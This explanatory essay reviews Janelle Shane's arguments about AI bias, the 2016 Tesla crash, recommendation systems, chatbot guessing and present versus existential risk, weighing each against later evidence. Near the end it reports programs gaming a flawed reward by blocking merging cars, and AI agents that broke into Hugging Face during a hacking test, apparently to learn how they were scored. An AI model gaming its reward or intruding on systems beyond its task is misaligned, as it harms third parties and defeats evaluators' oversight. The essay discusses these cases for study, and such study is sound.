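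Shane's point about arrests fits COMPAS better. According to the manual, the general score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense", but ProPublica notes that Northpointe counted arrests that led to charges in its own 2009 study. The difference can matter even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 defendants, 50 of whom commit another crime, and the police catch 40 of them in the first neighbourhood and 30 in the second. A score fitted to arrests would put the risk at 40 per cent in the first and 30 per cent in the second. Later arrests would appear to confirm the score, although defendants in both neighbourhoods are equally likely to reoffend.

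No one knows how far this happened in Broward County. ProPublica counted arrests too, so its study can't separate a difference in behaviour from a difference in policing. Shane's objection to the maker's claim of equal accuracy is sound, but it applies just as much to the error rates that ProPublica used against the maker.

The COMPAS manual says that the score identifies high-risk groups, not particular individuals, and that staff should expect to disagree with it in about 10 per cent of cases and override it when appropriate. A judge who reads a score of 8 as a verdict on the individual defendant goes beyond the manual and makes the mistake of treating a prediction as a recommendation, which Shane warns about.

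### Finding the bias and removing it

In the Penumbric interview, Shane says many organizations skip the first step of looking for bias. She would assume that any model trained on human decisions has learned human prejudice, then run a batch of test decisions to find it. For a résumé sorter, she suggests submitting candidates from different backgrounds and checking for trends that shouldn't be there. A stricter test would submit the same résumé twice, changing only "women's chess club" to "chess club", as the skin-cancer researchers changed only the ruler.

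Outsiders can run such tests without seeing the training data. Yu's example is *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. They found that the programs did worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then pledged to test more thoroughly and use more varied data.

Once a company has found a bias, Shane suggests that it may be able to edit the decisions the model learns from. If lenders know that two groups would have had equal approvals in a fair world, they can change the records to match and train the model on the edited version. This works in the invented hiring example. The company relabels 40 of the rejected women as hired, spread evenly, which raises the women's rate to 40 per cent both with the word "women's" (24 out of 60) and without it (376 out of 940). Nothing in the records then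 leads the model to mark the word down.

But the company must keep a record of who the women are, and it needs good grounds for believing them equally able. Shane concedes that hiring is harder than lending because the clues are subtle. She also warns in her book that editing may hide a bias instead of removing it. The remedy has a worse problem with COMPAS, because nobody has a list of the crimes that never led to an arrest.

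Defenders of these systems reply that a biased model at least exposes an existing bias. UnHerd argues that Amazon's tool undervalued women only because the company's recruiters had done so, and that Amazon now knows this. Dastin's report doesn't establish that much, for the reason given above about the training data. The general point is still a good one, because a company can test a model on a thousand altered résumés in an afternoon, which it can't do with a recruiter.

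Yu suggests that a model's consistency could even help in court, by turning scattered judgements into a recognizable pattern. In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a class action against Wal-Mart, partly because the plaintiffs couldn't show that managers had used their discretion in a common direction.

That only helps if someone can examine the software or its scores. ProPublica could study COMPAS because a Florida sheriff had to hand over the scores, but a private employer has no such duty. The ACLU explained in 2018 that a hiring tool can break US law without anyone intending to discriminate, but that lawsuits over such tools were very rare because people who never get an interview seldom learn what screened them out. It was also challenging a federal law that could make it a crime to test job websites for discrimination. Much commercial hiring software is secret, and secrecy makes bias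 laundering more effective.

### "Surface nastiness" in language models

Companies can now ask a large language model to judge an applicant without training one on their own records. Developers give these models extra training to stop them from producing insults and crude stereotypes. Shane told Scientific American that this had removed much of the "surface nastiness" but hadn't changed the underlying data, whose influence was "still there and still measurable".

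Anna Mills, who wrote the LibreTexts chapter, describes a 2024 study that supports Shane. Researchers at Stanford and Oxford tested how language models judged speakers of African American English. The models were more likely to suggest that these speakers have less prestigious jobs, be convicted of crimes and be sentenced to death. The models' stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments had ever recorded people holding about African Americans. Dialect acted as a proxy for race, much as the word "women's" on a résumé did for gender.

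Mills also tried a small test. She asked ChatGPT ten times to complete a sentence about the jobs that people who say "Estás ready?" tend to have, and it kept emphasizing working-class jobs. She doesn't report trying an English phrase for comparison, so her result is only weak evidence. The dialect study is much stronger evidence, but the models it tested are now old, and judging a speaker from a few lines of dialect is very different from ranking complete résumés. The study doesn't show how a current model would treat a woman's application. Extra training could leave the old penalty in place, remove it or favour her, so an employer should test for bias in either direction.

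## Her case for worrying about present AI rather than science-fiction AI

Shane uses misread pictures and prejudiced hiring tools to support a larger claim, that people should worry about the AI they already have and not the kind they know from films. She made the case in 2019 and 2020, in her book, her TED talk and several interviews. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Present AI has roughly the computing power of an earthworm, so it can't decide to rebel.
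2. AI with human-level ability is unlikely in our lifetimes.
3. Limited systems already influence loans, parole, job applications and driving, and they make serious mistakes.
4. So the AI to prepare for is the AI we have.

In the TED talk, transcribed on Amara, Shane says that AI in films goes wrong because it has its own goals, and that real AI is "not nearly smart enough for that". In November 2019, the host of Science Friday asked her about machines that outsmart people and take over. She sided with the researchers who don't expect them in our lifetimes, and added, "Probably not even close." A year later she told Penumbric that she leaned towards "many decades or many hundreds of years".

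Shane gave two reasons for worrying about present AI rather than science-fiction AI. First, one biological neuron does the work of several artificial ones and also uses chemical signals that nobody fully understands, so comparing neuron counts makes the machine look more capable than it is. Second, people misjudge which tasks are hard. They assume chess is difficult because educated people play it and that answering a phone is easy because the job pays badly, but computers had mastered chess and were still bad at answering phones.

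In support of the third premise, Shane writes in the book extract in Outlook Business that algorithms that assess parole cases, loan applications and résumés can be "just as prejudiced as the humans they're supposed to replace".

Shane states her priority only in general terms, ending the TED talk by telling people to prepare for the AI "that we actually have in the present day". She doesn't ask anyone to stop studying advanced AI in the talk or these interviews. Readers who conclude that she does are adding their own assumption that the two concerns compete for the same attention. She also doesn't think human-like AI would be harmless. She told Penumbric that making one would be wrong because its makers would be creating a person for profit or research, and that she was relieved that it didn't seem to be coming.

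The added premise needs an argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks. An unlikely disaster can still deserve attention if it is bad enough, which is why people insure their houses against fire. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that present harms may worsen existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. If so, some work on today's systems addresses both.

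### The 2016 Tesla crash

Shane's most serious example in the talk is a fatal accident. As she tells it, a driver was using Tesla's Autopilot on city streets, although it was designed for highways, when a truck drove out in front and the car failed to brake. The AI had learned to recognize trucks from behind, so it apparently mistook the side of this one for a road sign and treated it as safe to drive under.

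The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its findings differ from her account in several ways. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car was doing 74 mph on a four-lane divided highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. But the highway had ordinary junctions, and according to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering was for roads with entry and exit ramps. (The manual also warned against using it on city streets, which may be why they appear in Shane's version.) The car didn't enforce this restriction, and its software classed the highway as a "preferred roadway" and would have let the driver go at up to 90 mph.

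Shane is partly right about the training data. NHTSA (2017), the federal car-safety regulator's report, says the camera system classified vehicles using a large set of pictures of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer wasn't a proper target for it. But the radar was also designed for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, and automatic braking needed the camera and radar to agree, so better pictures alone might not have saved the driver. A Mercedes that NHTSA tested alongside a Tesla didn't respond effectively to crossing traffic either, and none of the manufacturers NHTSA contacted had designed their emergency braking for that. As for the road sign, the NTSB found no record that the car had detected the truck as anything.

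Shane also leaves out what the two drivers did. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and it detected the car driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. He was warned seven times to hold the wheel. He last acted almost two minutes before the crash, when he raised the cruising speed, although NHTSA calculated that he should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

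The crash still supports Shane's general case, because a driver trusted a limited system too much, and she told Science Friday's listeners not to do that. But her summary of many such failures, "the AI got confused", doesn't describe this one well. The system did not detect crossing trucks because nobody had designed it to. Without a smarter AI, Tesla could have used the car's map data to keep Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers add limits of that kind.

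### Recommendation systems

Shane's other large-scale example is the software that picks what people see next on YouTube and Facebook. She says in the talk that companies optimize it for clicks and views, and that one way it gets them is by recommending conspiracy theories and bigotry. The book extract goes further, saying that YouTube takes people "in a few short clicks from mainstream news to videos by hate groups".

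An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the reward function is expected viewing time, the chance of a click multiplied by the minutes watched. A news clip with a 10 per cent chance of a click and four minutes of viewing scores 0.4. A conspiracy video with a 5 per cent chance and 20 minutes scores 1.0, so the system recommends it, whether or not it is true. Shane blames the companies as well as the software. In a passage quoted in *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, she writes that corporations without moral oversight "can sometimes act like AIs with faulty reward functions".

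That explains why a recommender might favour extreme videos, but most later measurements of YouTube suggest that it seldom leads ordinary viewers to hate groups. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most of the viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for them.

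In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the software's influence from the viewer's. Their bots first copied real people's viewing histories. Some then followed only YouTube's recommendations, while others kept copying the person's actual choices. Viewing was less partisan for the bots that followed the recommendations, especially when they had copied a heavy partisan.

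Some evidence supports Shane. Haroon and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 automated accounts and found that problematic channels became more common as an account followed successive recommendations, most of all for accounts trained on right-wing videos. These channels remained a small share of the total. Shane may also have been describing an older YouTube, since the company announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, and the browsing records date from after that change.

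More recent experiments measure opinions. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site and found little effect on their political attitudes, at least in the short term. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports a bigger effect. Users whom researchers moved from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023 became more conservative on some issues. So recommendation software can change political views, but these changes are much smaller than going from news videos to hate groups in a few clicks.

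### The forecast after seven years

Shane was wrong when she told Science Friday that we would be "stuck with these narrow algorithms for a long time yet". On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

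Current AI systems are broad, which counts against the possible defense of Shane that mathematics is like chess, a narrow field in which she always expected AI to astonish people. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a software project of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. Claude is a general-purpose language model that other people use to draft letters or plan dinner.

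Her facts about neurons were right, but she wrongly assumed that a machine must be nearly as complex as a brain to do a wide range of what a brain does. Her point that people are bad at guessing which tasks will be hard for computers has held up better, though it was also a reason to doubt her own forecast.

### Sounding right

Shane's warning about false but plausible answers has held up better. She told Penumbric in 2020 that training barely penalized a text model for a wrong number in an otherwise familiar sentence. Her example was an AI writing that whales evolved 50 million years ago when, she said, the truth was "more like 10 million". The earliest whales did live about 50 million years ago, so the AI's figure was right and hers was wrong, which shows how hard it is to catch a plausible wrong number.

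She took a stronger line in an interview with Scientific American, which appeared in a special edition in March 2025. She said that any task where the correct answer matters is "not a good use for generative AI", because of a "fundamental mismatch" between what people want and what these models learn to do. She worried about people asking chatbots what is poisonous to dogs, and about AI-generated guides to picking mushrooms.

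The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to guess)

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm put the rate at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it gave 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 per cent would mean about 24 wrong answers and a rate of 4 per cent about two.

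So when a leading model lacks the answer, it may still guess more often than not. The wide range also suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing, which counts against Shane's word "fundamental".

Her rule about correct answers is also too broad. A proof has to be correct, and the Yang–Mills proof succeeded because a proof checker, an ordinary rule-based program, rejects any step that doesn't follow. Similarly, Shane praised AI in drug discovery because researchers test its suggestions in the lab. But someone whose dog has just eaten a houseplant usually can't check an AI's answer. A better rule is not to rely on an answer that matters unless someone or something can check it.

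Her blog posts from autumn 2026 are on lighter subjects. In her November post *Laser Light Cannon*, Shane (2026) reviewed a cartoon weapon and complained that its owner had stored it without a lens cap.

### Exactly what we asked for

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, share Shane's fear of a machine that does exactly what it's told. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the problem to that of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. These researchers differ from Shane in thinking that a machine with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, because it gets better at achieving that goal.

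Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained programs of varying ability on flawed reward functions and found that the more capable ones often got a higher score while doing worse at what the designers wanted. In one simulation, the program controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. The more capable programs learned to stop cars from merging.

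It's easy to see why with invented numbers. Suppose there are ten cars on the highway and two on the ramp. If the two merge, everyone slows to 45 mph, and the average is 45. If they stay put, the other ten can do 60:

(10 × 60 + 2 × 0) / 12 = 50

The score goes up, and two people never get home. A weaker program that failed to discover this trick would have been safer.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's survival without reaching human level. If so, Shane's second premise wouldn't have been enough even if her forecast had come true.

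In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, showed the same problem outside a simulation. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison (2026), who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's presentation, calls it an "accidental attack". The evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

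This fits Shane's principle that AI takes the path of least resistance. It is like her example of the robot that falls over to reach point B, except that the robot could only rearrange its own parts. The agents don't seem to have been rebelling as AI does in films, so she was right about that too. But "not smart enough" is the wrong explanation, because less capable agents couldn't have broken in.

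Preparing for the AI we have is still good advice, but in 2026 it means preparing for very capable systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who chose the three kinds of AI risk that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to the Tesla crash, came eighth.

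### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

People can still argue for putting present harms first without Shane's forecast, by claiming that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this claim into two steps: the talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions both steps. For instance, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

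In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 from Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. One group read nothing, as a control. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

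The items about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same items changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
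| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Distraction would show up as a negative number, and only one of the numbers is negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (*P* = 0.051), and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Only the +0.18 was significant after that correction. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

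These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about biased software, but they don't test the effect of years of such headlines. They are also limited evidence about institutions, because participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, whereas a foundation with one grant to give has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention remain open questions.
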